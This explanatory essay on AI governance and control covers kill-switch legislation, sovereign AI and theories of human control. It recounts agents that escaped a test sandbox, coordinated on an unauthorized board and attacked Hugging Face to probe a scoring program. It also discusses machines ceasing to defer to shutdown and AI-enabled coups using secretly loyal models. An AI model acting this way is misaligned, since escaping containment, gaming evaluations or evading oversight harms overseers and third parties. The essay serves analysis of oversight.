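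The dispute was still in the courts in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to base a prediction on. Meanwhile, the appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, and the California court's injunction blocks the broader ban.

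### What other countries can hold

Foreign customers, who in June included allied governments, can't sue the US government or vote it out as American customers can. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

One response is "sovereign AI", a loosely defined term for AI that a country can use without another country's permission. Woodward and Rogoyski think it unrealistic for most countries to train their own frontier models. They cite estimates that the cost of a final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A determined country could train something like last year's best model fairly cheaply, but it would have to keep doing so. They recommend that countries instead secure the means to run models, through local machines, copies of open weights, and guarantees of access.

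Local inference means running models on machines inside the country, at least for sensitive government work and essential services such as power and water. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which many countries could afford. No foreign company could then cut off access to the machines. But the chips would still come from abroad, and a foreign government could block replacements. The machines also need a model to run, and a licensed closed model might leave the country as exposed to the developer's home government as a hosted one would. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found in an index of sovereign AI projects that about 70% had a foreign partner, usually an American one. It concluded that national data centres mostly move a country's dependence from one part of the American industry to another.

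Britain lost access to Fable in June along with everyone else, even though it has strong researchers, has committed £2 billion to public computing, and runs a large AI supercomputer in Bristol, Isambard-AI. It can run good models at home and test foreign ones, but Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

Retained weights are copies of open models that a country stores itself. Woodward and Rogoyski stress storing them because a government can shut down a download site or a foreign hosting service as easily as it can cut off access to a closed model. If Washington also restricted Chinese open-weight models, as officials were reportedly considering in July, a country's access to both its American service and its Chinese fallback could be at risk. A stored copy would still work, but it would become outdated, and China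 could decide not to publish the next model. Open models still trail closed ones, particularly at hacking, which is a problem for a country that wants them for cyber defence. But they are good enough for much of the routine work, such as sorting through security logs and deciding which software to patch first.

Guarantees of access are agreements between governments. A dependent country could ask the United States to publish its criteria for cutting off access to a model, consult allies beforehand, exempt them where possible and compensate them otherwise. Of the three options, only this one would keep the newest models available, but it is also the only one the other government can break. The dependent country may also have to make concessions. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United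 States.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, though a US ally, paid for its own system, Galileo, because it didn't fully trust American assurances. The comparison explains why allies want an alternative, but it makes building one look too easy. A navigation system remains useful for decades with maintenance, but a country that trained a frontier model would have to train another, probably at greater cost, to have one the following year.

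Some dependent countries could make a guarantee more credible because they can withhold something American AI companies need. The Netherlands has ASML, for example, and Taiwan has TSMC. A Dutch threat to withhold ASML's lithography machines would be extreme and would hurt the Netherlands too, but being able to make it gives the Dutch bargaining power that Kenya, for example, lacks.

Organizations can also reduce the risk by using more than one supplier. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of a long interruption in a given year. If the interruptions are independent, the chance that both have one that year is 0.25%. But if both are American, and there is a 2% chance that the US government cuts off foreign access to all American models, the chance is at least 2%, however many American suppliers the customer uses. This is why Woodward and Rogoyski recommend suppliers in different producing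 countries, with an open-weight model at home as a further fallback. They also want organizations to practise switching.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. They acknowledge that they are generalizing from one order that lasted 18 days, and that American companies earn so much abroad that cutting off foreigners is bad business. The concern may therefore be an overreaction. Still, their argument seems enough to justify keeping a stored copy of a model and a few machines to run it, though not necessarily a national frontier laboratory.

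### The AI Kill Switch Act

In June, Anthropic objected to the way the government used its veto, but in its statement it supported a government power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has cited the June order in arguing for such a law. He writes that Washington had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies", and had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

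The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, co-introduced on 23 July, would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models and cut off users. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to do either after a "covered incident". These include a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or unintentionally killing at least ten people or causing $100 million in damage. The response would have to be proportionate, so the secretary might only slow a system down or suspend certain accounts. The company would have to preserve the model's weights. It could ask the secretary to reconsider, which would not suspend the order, and could go to the appeals court in Washington.

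The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others as a service and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. A company that just met the revenue threshold would be earning about $1.4 million a day from the system, so the fine would ruin it. A company that earned $10 billion a year from it, or about $27 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay the fine, though the government could also take it to court.

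The bill probably wouldn't have allowed the secretary to shut Fable down based on the facts that either side gave in June. A jailbreak demonstrated by a tester is not a covered incident, because the definition excludes structured testing. But the bill doesn't change the Commerce Department's export powers, so officials could still send a letter like the one in June.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered the summer's other well-known case, the attack on Hugging Face, either, because the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but he probably did not write it in response, since the draft on his website is dated 13 July, more than a week before the disclosure.

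It also does little about downloaded models, since a company that only publishes weights doesn't offer a service. The secretary could revise the definitions every year, taking into account how developers release their weights, but no definition would let a developer cut off access to a model that people have already downloaded.

Politicians also disagree about who should decide when to use a switch. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants to leave the decision to the companies that own the models. Those companies can already cut off access to models they host, as Anthropic demonstrated in June, so his proposal would mainly keep the government from ordering a shutdown. The same article reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called a kill switch "not enough" and wants continuous automated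 monitoring. Monitoring would complement a switch, since somebody has to notice that a system is misbehaving before anyone can decide to stop it.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before newly elected members take their seats on 3 January. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supported a kill switch and hoped for action on AI by then. If Congress doesn't pass the bill in time, Lieu will have to introduce it again, but he will then be a member of the House leadership. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Trump could still veto the bill.

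## Whether the holder can direct the system

A kill switch would let a company or an official stop an AI system that misbehaves, but developers would prefer a system that behaves well from the start. That requires direction, meaning that the system does what its holder intends and nothing else. A system can fall short by ignoring an instruction, or by carrying it out and then doing something unintended, as Tern did when it repaired the insurer's software and then broke into a supplier's network.

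Direction also requires the system's behaviour to depend on what the holder intends. A passenger on a train to Lyon may get where he wants to go, but he doesn't direct the train, which would go there even if he changed his mind halfway. A holder directs a system over some range of tasks and circumstances if, within that range, the system would have acted differently to match a different intention. The range matters because a model may follow instructions reliably when it summarizes contracts but much less reliably six hours into a hacking test.

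Someone can own an AI system, be able to shut it off and be legally responsible for it, yet be unable to direct it. A woman may own a dog that never comes when she calls, even though she can shut it in the kitchen and a court may make her pay if it bites the postman. The dog may obey a neighbour who walks it, although he doesn't own it, can't shut it away and isn't liable for its bites.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which works before or during an operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which mostly involves setting policy or finding out afterwards what went wrong. A company with complete logs and a conscientious review committee still may not learn what its agents did until days later.

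### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners feared that such weapons would create a "responsibility gap", in which a machine kills the wrong people and nobody is to blame. Diplomats adopted the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tried to define it by adapting a theory of free will. On that theory, people control their actions if whatever produces the actions responds to reasons and is their own.

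"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems: A Philosophical Account" proposes two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Under the tracing condition, its actions have to trace back to at least one person who designed or uses it, understands what it can do, and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

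Engineers usually think of control as a causal link between an operator and a machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* points out that tracking is a more abstract relation, in which the system's behaviour varies with people's reasons. A soldier who presses a button whenever a screen prompts him has a causal link to the weapon, but the weapon's behaviour may not vary with any of his reasons.

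A thermostat tracks only one human reason, somebody's wish to keep the room at 20 degrees, and takes no account of an open window or the gas bill. Its behavior is easy to trace to a person, since whoever sets the dial knows what it does.

An employee tracks many more reasons, including some that her employer never mentioned. If he tells her to reduce the company's tax bill, she will look for deductions and probably not forge receipts. If she does forge them, the action traces back to her, because she is a person who understands her work well, even if her employer does not.

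An AI agent can respond to many reasons, as the employee can, but it can no more be held responsible than the thermostat can. Tracing therefore has to lead to a designer or a user, who may understand the agent's work no better than the employer understands tax law. On the night of the break-in, Tern tracked the insurer's wish to have faults repaired but not the supplier's reasons for wanting to be left alone. Its developer understood in general that agents overreach, but it is doubtful that anyone understood this agent well enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

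A system can also lack meaningful human control even when its holder directs it perfectly. If a gang's agent robs exactly the people the gang chooses, the gang directs it, but the agent does not track the victims' moral reasons. Having a person in the loop does not guarantee direction or meaningful human control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that a human supervisor may be ineffective when a system works faster, and on a larger scale, than any human can follow.

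### Control inversion

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that no holder could direct a superintelligence. He predicts that such systems would take power from their makers instead of giving it to them. He counts a system as under meaningful human control only if people can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

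He argues that control is adversarial. It puts people in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and they would lose no matter what restrictions they started with. He also argues that even without a conflict, a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think so much faster and more deeply than people that human control would become impossible or meaningless. His third argument is that competition pushes companies to delegate more and more to AI and to neglect whatever control they could have had.

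The argument about speed rests on an analogy with a chief executive whose company runs 50 times as fast as she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks. If one decision per company hour needs her approval, she receives 1,200 a day and has 24 seconds for each if she does nothing else in an eight-hour day. In Clark's (2025) retelling in *Import AI 435*, her well-meaning staff find ways to work around her. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this "quite persuasive".

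It is persuasive about decisions that need her judgment at the time. But people already control some processes much too fast for them by setting limits in advance. American stock exchanges automatically halt trading when a main share index falls by 7%, so nobody has to react within a millisecond. This works because a computer can measure a 7% fall, but a superintelligence would be working mostly on questions that can't be settled so easily by measurement, such as whether a business plan is against the shareholders' interests.

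The argument from conflict has a different weakness, since it depends on the system having aims that oppose its holder's. If superintelligent systems turn out to have such aims, Aguirre is probably right about who would win. Clark takes the misbehaviour of today's models as a reason to believe Aguirre's predictions. That misbehaviour shows that training can leave a model with dispositions nobody wanted, but not that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. Evidence that more capable models are harder to direct, given similar training effort, would support Aguirre's predictions more strongly.

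A principle from the 1950s helps explain why direction is harder than shutting a system down. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby showed that if a controller faces *D* different disturbances and has *R* different responses, it can't reduce the number of different outcomes below

*D* / *R*,

provided that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. A thermostat that can only turn the heating on or off is no use in a heatwave. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists this "requisite variety" among four things that control needs, along with setting goals, a control loop and goal alignment. A supervisor who can only approve or refuse an agent's plans would seem to have very little variety. But the proviso fails for a switch, because a system that has stopped does nothing, whatever it was about to do. One response is enough to stop a system in any state, whereas steering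 it takes a suitable response for each.

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes, much as Aguirre does, that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. He illustrates four kinds of control with a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where it is safe. Under what he calls aligned control, it works out that she probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes her to the gym without waiting for orders, because exercise would do her good. The car becomes more helpful from explicit to aligned control, but at every step the passenger has less control over what it does.

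Yampolskiy also considers an order to disobey, which a system can't obey without disobeying. So no system can follow every possible order, but that is hardly a reason to distrust one that follows all the others.

Aguirre concludes that the first company or country to build superintelligence would not control or possess it for long, if at all. He allows that developers might produce a controllable superintelligence by formally verifying it and expanding its abilities gradually, but he thinks this would mean reversing almost everything they do now.

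### What the containment proof rules out

A result from computability theory might seem to rule out that exception. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues, proves that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it would harm people.

The argument starts from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly in every case. Suppose there were one, called HALTS. Then somebody could write a program *D* that takes the text of any program, uses HALTS to check whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite: *D* runs forever if the program would stop, and stops if the program would run forever. Given its own text, *D* stops if and only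 if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so HALTS can't exist.

Now suppose there were a procedure, HARM, that correctly decided whether any program would harm people. Take any program *P* with an input *x*, and write a new program *Q* with two steps:

1. Run *P* on *x*, sealed off so that it can't affect anyone.
2. If *P* stops, do something harmful.

*Q* harms people if and only if *P* stops, so applying HARM to *Q* would show whether *P* stops. Since *P* could be any program, HARM would solve the halting problem. HARM therefore can't exist either. A containment system that had to let every harmless program run and block every harmful one would need HARM, so it is impossible too.

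The theorem rules out a single procedure that is always right about all programs, but it is still possible to be right about a particular one. For example, a program that prints the word "hello" ten times will clearly stop. In 2009, Australian researchers completed a mathematical proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its specification requires. A checker can also avoid the problem by sometimes answering "don't know". An operator who runs only programs that come with a proof of safety will reject some harmless programs, but the theorem doesn't prevent the operator from rejecting all the harmful ones.

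Aguirre has this kind of verification in mind. In an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*, he suggests proving narrow properties, such as that a person can always shut a program down. Where proof isn't feasible, he asks for a numerical probability of a given failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide for aircraft. He concedes that such proofs are currently possible only for short programs and simple properties.

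The practical obstacles to verifying AI are therefore more serious than the theorem. A large model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers that no programmer chose, and "harm" has no agreed definition that a proof could use. Proving that a switch works is more realistic than proving that an agent will always do what its owner meant.

### How developers direct the systems they have

Hundreds of millions of people give AI models instructions and mostly get something close to what they asked for. Developers achieve this by training models to follow instructions, limiting what the models may do, and monitoring them.

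Training a model to follow instructions can make it much easier to direct without making it bigger. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of the language model GPT-3 on examples written by people and on people's ratings of its answers. Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion. But this training rewards whatever the raters approve of, and they can't reliably rate work they don't understand.

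*The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines when a capable system would have a reason to accept correction. It models a machine that aims to benefit its owner but is unsure what would. Suppose the machine estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she can tell which case she is in, letting her decide is worth 6 on average, because she permits the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The machine therefore does best by letting her decide whether to switch it off.

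If she judges wrongly with probability *e*, deferring to her is worth

6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*,

which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. The machine also loses its reason to defer if it becomes certain that the action is good. A superintelligence might be both more certain than its owner and a better judge than she is. And the model assumes from the start that the machine wants to benefit her, so it shows how direction could protect a switch, not how to get direction.

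The economist Joshua Gans gives a stranger reason for hope in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which could gain power by creating a stronger AI to get it on its behalf. The stronger AI might then take all the resources for itself, so the first AI faces the same control problem that people do and may decide not to create it. This works only if gaining power requires building a separate agent, because an AI that could improve itself without changing its goal would avoid the risk.

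Developers can also give a system less to decide. This is easiest if people use AI as a resource in Drexler's sense, with each service doing one bounded task. Aguirre's essay recommends a similar approach, which he calls "Tool AI". He thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence, and would allow systems with one or two of these, subject to safeguards. A chess program, for example, plays brilliantly and needs no supervision. But developers have a commercial reason to build agents with all three, because customers pay for them.

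*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that AI systems must stay under direct human control and should owe people something like a professional adviser's duties, including loyalty, openness about what they do, and getting informed consent for important decisions. It also proposes giving operators forecasting tools, because a person can approve a decision without foreseeing its consequences. These aims are sensible, but human advisers keep their duties partly because a court can fine them or end their careers, and a model has no career to lose. A model's loyalty would have to come from training, and developers don't yet know how to guarantee that training will produce it.

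### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its most capable models. It had reduced their safeguards for the tests and ran them in an environment it believed was isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running these models got out and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

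METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been meant more to understand how the test's scoring program worked than to steal the answers.

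The size of the test made some overreach likely. If each of 1,200 agents had a one in a thousand chance of trying to leave, and they acted independently, the chance of at least one trying would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. These agents were not independent, so one agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others. People also could not easily have kept up with the messages. Reading 70,000 of them at one a minute would take one person 29 working weeks, so in practice an AI monitor would have to do most of the reading.

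Aguirre's five requirements separate what OpenAI still had in July from what it had lost:

| Requirement | During the incident |
|---|---|
| People can understand the system | METR could study the agents' reasoning and messages in August. OpenAI did not understand what they were doing in time to prevent the attack. |
| People can change its goals | OpenAI held the weights and could retrain the models, but not in the middle of an attack it hadn't noticed. |
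| People can set limits on its behaviour | The agents crossed the main limit, the edge of the test environment. |
| People can overrule its decisions | Nobody could overrule a decision they didn't know about. |
| People can shut it down | OpenAI could act against the agents once it knew, a week after the attack had ended. |

Woodward and Rogoyski reject the description, used in many news reports, of the models as having gone rogue. They think it distracts from people's mistakes in reducing the safeguards and then failing to isolate the environment properly. They write that the models followed OpenAI's instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and that the operators had not reliably enforced any boundary.

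*The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned managers months earlier that nobody was adequately monitoring the new models during tests. They were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If the report is accurate, some people at OpenAI understood the danger well enough for the agents' actions to trace back to the company. That would strengthen the case for holding OpenAI responsible, as a legal advocacy group is trying to do in a lawsuit under California's anti-hacking law, but it wouldn't mean that OpenAI was directing the agents.

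Woodward and Rogoyski go too far, however, when they say that the models did as instructed. OpenAI told the agents to pass a hacking test. As far as anyone has reported, it did not tell them to set up a message board or attack a company outside the test. An employee given the same instructions would have known that the test did not extend to strangers' computers, even if they were accessible. The failure of containment made it possible for the agents to get out, but they did so because direction had also failed.

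Whether OpenAI controlled its models depends on which reading is correct. If the agents escaped control, OpenAI could not direct them, even though it possessed the weights and owned everything it could own in them. It was in the position of a driver whose brakes fail. If people failed to contain the agents, OpenAI may have been able to direct them and not done so, like a driver who parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake.

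Woodward and Rogoyski's reading is also the more hopeful one, since they point out that any organization can practise containment on its own machines. But a company that relies on containment has partly given up on directing the system, since most employers can direct their accountants without confining them. Containment that works on this year's agents also might not work on next year's if the company is testing their ability to get through barriers.

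Görgen reports that in 2026 OpenAI agents also entered websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions before OpenAI did. In September, after OpenAI announced new safeguards, another agent escaped its training environment and reached a public chatbot. Several escapes in different settings suggest that neither the containment nor the training was good enough, although a single escape from a test with reduced safeguards is weak evidence of how models behave for ordinary customers.

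### "People must remain in control of the future"

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. They ask every leading laboratory to make the same commitment, and propose two principles for shared standards. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer must show that its safeguards are sufficient before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

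They give an unusual reason for the limits, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding". An aligned AI is supposed to do what people want, but people can get what they want without directing the system, like the passenger to Lyon. If an AI faithfully pursued people's present goals and would keep doing so after they changed their minds, it would be aligned with them now, but they would not be directing it.

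A defender of alignment could reply that a perfectly aligned AI would change course when people did. That answers the problem of the train, but not the problem of understanding. The online essay *What Success Might Look Like* imagines Alice, who runs a superintelligence laboratory. An AI assistant orders her breakfast, carries out her plans and briefs her on research that she can't follow. Even if the system tracks her reasons perfectly, the tracing condition requires someone who understands what the system can do. Alice doesn't, so she can direct it only towards results she can describe and recognize. That may be enough for ordering breakfast, but it gives her much less control over research whose purpose she has to take on trust. Altman and Brockman's claim therefore seems right, though "beyond our control" will usually be a matter of degree.

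One proposed remedy is to limit the system's abilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this capability control and distinguishes it from motivation selection, which means giving a system suitable goals. Limiting a system's abilities would make it easier to direct by keeping it understandable to humans. It would not help against people who can direct their AI and use it to stage a coup.

OpenAI wants to set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* places, its perplexity is

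exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

Perplexity can mislead when it is used to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues reported in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next word than even quite small language models, which nobody would have called superintelligent. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures that OpenAI published, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity also measures only the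 model, so GPT-6 Astra has the same perplexity in both of the harnesses that gave it such different scores on ARC-AGI-3. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its system far more capable by improving the harness.

OpenAI's criterion for passing the first threshold is more promising. The developer would have to show that people can still monitor what its models do, which OpenAI says has become harder as they have grown more capable. Monitoring was among the things that failed in July. But someone independent would need to test the monitoring, since a developer with a release schedule has a reason to think its own is good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't specify who would check compliance, what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules, or where the first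 limit should be. In a message reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

Other critics doubt that Altman means it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks him for worrying about the speed of AI while running one of the companies that sets it. Landymore notes that Amodei had announced hours earlier that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* questions whether the proposals will be carried out, as OpenAI announced still more powerful models in the months after its agents' attacks, and the post doesn't ask for legislation.

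OpenAI says it did stop. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. That cost is a good argument for shared rules, because a laboratory that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful one. It is a weaker argument for leaving the rules to the laboratories, since each would save money if the others complied and it did not.

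## Whether capability gives power over other people

A developer whose AI system did exactly what it intended might still have no more power over other people than a law firm with unusually good lawyers. Warnings about domination need an argument that leads from the system to the people. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. An actor gains a large lead in general capability.
2. Others can't match it in time.
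3. The actor can direct the system.
4. The actor can turn the capability into economic, military or political power.
5. Nobody stops the actor in time.

If all five conditions hold, the actor can dominate other people. Even with a long lead and an obedient system, it can do so only if it can convert capability into power and no one can stop it.

Both questions are largely about speed. Say that the lead lasts *L* months, conversion takes *K* months, and opponents need *S* months to notice and respond. The actor succeeds only if

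*K* < *L* and *K* < *S*.

An actor with a four-month lead can't use it to take over the world's car industry, because building factories takes years. But it might wreck a rival's data centres, which the rival would have to rebuild before catching up. That would lengthen the lead and leave time for slower projects. So the actor may only need to finish this first move within the original four months.

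### From a lead to world domination

Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He argues that whether one project gains such an advantage depends heavily on how fast AI improves after reaching roughly human level. If a system became vastly superhuman within days, the leading project would probably have no competitor at the same stage, even if others were only months behind. If the improvement took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

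Bostrom lists six skills that would help an AI turn capability into power: improving intelligence itself, strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research and making money. A system could start with one and use it to acquire others. For instance, it could steal money by hacking, then use the money to hire laboratory workers who don't know who is employing them. In Bostrom's main scenario, the AI takes over for itself and keeps its preparations secret until resistance would be useless, so even opponents who could respond quickly don't get the chance. An owner with an obedient AI could take the same steps. Bostrom suggests the AI might build molecular nanotechnology, which doesn't exist, and a reader who doubts that research can produce it quickly has reason to doubt the scenario.

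*Superintelligence Strategy* describes more familiar routes to power. Many capable AI agents would amount to a skilled workforce, so a country's economic power would depend on how good its AI was and how many chips it had for running that AI. A military lead could give a state "subnuclear dominance", which would let it subdue opponents, perhaps by destroying their infrastructure through hacking, though their nuclear weapons would still deter it from going too far. Or the lead could give it a "strategic monopoly", which would let it escape nuclear retaliation too and leave its rivals at its mercy.

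Nuclear deterrence works because some weapons, mainly those on submarines and mobile launchers, would survive a surprise attack. An AI that located all of them, or a missile defence that stopped whatever was left, would remove the threat of retaliation. Locating nearly all of them isn't enough, because a single missed submarine could destroy several cities. If a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is about 60%. At 99% each, it is about 90%. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the attack. A strategic monopoly therefore requires near-perfect technology and a government willing to risk its own cities on it, whereas dominance below the nuclear level looks much easier to get.

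The same paper compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. The Spanish had steel, horses and guns that the Aztecs lacked, but Hernán Cortés would probably have lost with only his own few hundred men. He took the Aztec capital in 1521 with tens of thousands of Tlaxcalan and other local allies, after a smallpox epidemic had killed many of its defenders.

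### Replacing the people rulers need

Rulers also need people at home. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Legislators, some of whom climbed the fence to get in, voted to end martial law within about three hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April and credited the quick vote partly to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

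Even dictators have so far needed soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and all of these people can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a ruler would not need their consent.

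Replacing people with obedient AI systems could make a plot much easier to keep secret. If a plot requires 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. If it instead requires 20 people and many AI systems that don't expose it, that chance is about 82%.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which a small group could get such systems:

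- A head of state or other leader could openly have AI systems built to obey him personally, perhaps by replacing officials who owe loyalty to the constitution.
- Someone with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty that ordinary tests miss. If that model helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.
- A few people, such as the heads of a laboratory, could have exclusive use of a model that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

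Proposed safeguards against an AI-assisted coup include training AI systems to refuse to help, inspecting models for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several developers, and giving legislators and courts access to strong models as well. Training models to refuse could make a coup harder than it is now. Copies of one model will probably all comply or all refuse, whereas soldiers disagree among themselves. If the copies all refuse, the plotter can't find a willing few, as he could among soldiers. This uniformity also makes it very important who decides what the model refuses, and a ruler who gets hold of the weights may be able to train the refusals out.

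Soldiers would be hard to replace with AI. A language model can't block the doors of a parliament, and armed robots that could replace an army would take years to build in large numbers. Surveillance would be much easier to automate. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and still relied on informers. A government with enough compute could have AI systems read everybody's messages with far fewer staff.

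In the comments on the online version, *AI-enabled coups*, one reader objects that people who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for a disloyal AI to take that power for itself, because they would have to trust the systems with the coup and couldn't easily have humans watch over them. That is a good reason for a would-be dictator to hesitate, though overconfident people have attempted coups before. Everyone else would lose power whether the dictator or the AI ended up with it.

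### Capability without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that capability does not automatically bring power. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. An AI system could likewise be extremely capable but have little power if people limited what it could reach and checked what it did.

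They also think AI will spread slowly. A laboratory has to turn a method into a useful product, and then organizations have to change how they work. The second step is usually slower, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of the cases when researchers checked it in a hospital.

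Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly arguing against the fear that an AI will take over, and their distinction between capability and power applies only partly to an AI's owner. A start-up with a brilliant model has no police force and may have little access to ministers. A president already has a police force but lacks people who will follow unlawful orders. AI would only have to remove that limit to increase his power.

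The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He compares three industrial revolutions and finds that the winners were the countries that spread a general-purpose technology widely through their economies, though they weren't always first to invent it or dominant in the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain, helped by many ordinary mechanical engineers who could put new machinery to use. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans feared it. Japan never overtook the United States, which was quicker to use computers across the rest of its economy.

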